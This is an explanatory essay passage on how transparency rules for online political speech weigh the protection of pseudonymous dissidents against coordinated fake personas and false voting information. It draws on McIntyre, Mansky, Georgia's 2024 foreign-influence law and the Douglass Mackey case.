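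Transparency rules can put dissidents at risk, because they often need to hide who they are. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. An Iranian activist who posts under a false name has far more to lose than she did. Governments have also used transparency laws against their critics. Georgia's 2024 law on "foreign influence" required groups with more than 20% foreign funding to register as serving a foreign power, and many of those groups were critics of the government.

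A carefully written rule can distinguish an activist who uses one pseudonym from an operator who runs thirty personas that agree with each other. Both hide a name, but the operator also misleads readers about how many people hold a view. The rule could allow pseudonyms and prohibit posing as several independent people, with a court deciding whether the state may learn who is behind an account. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as a persecuted group whose members share several accounts for safety.

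An identity rule also doesn't stop a politician from lying under their own name. Most democracies leave that to opponents, journalists and defamation law. The strongest case for an exception is false information about how to vote, which officials can check against a published rule. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court said it didn't doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Even so, convictions are hard to secure. Douglass Mackey posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, and a jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against their right to vote. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.
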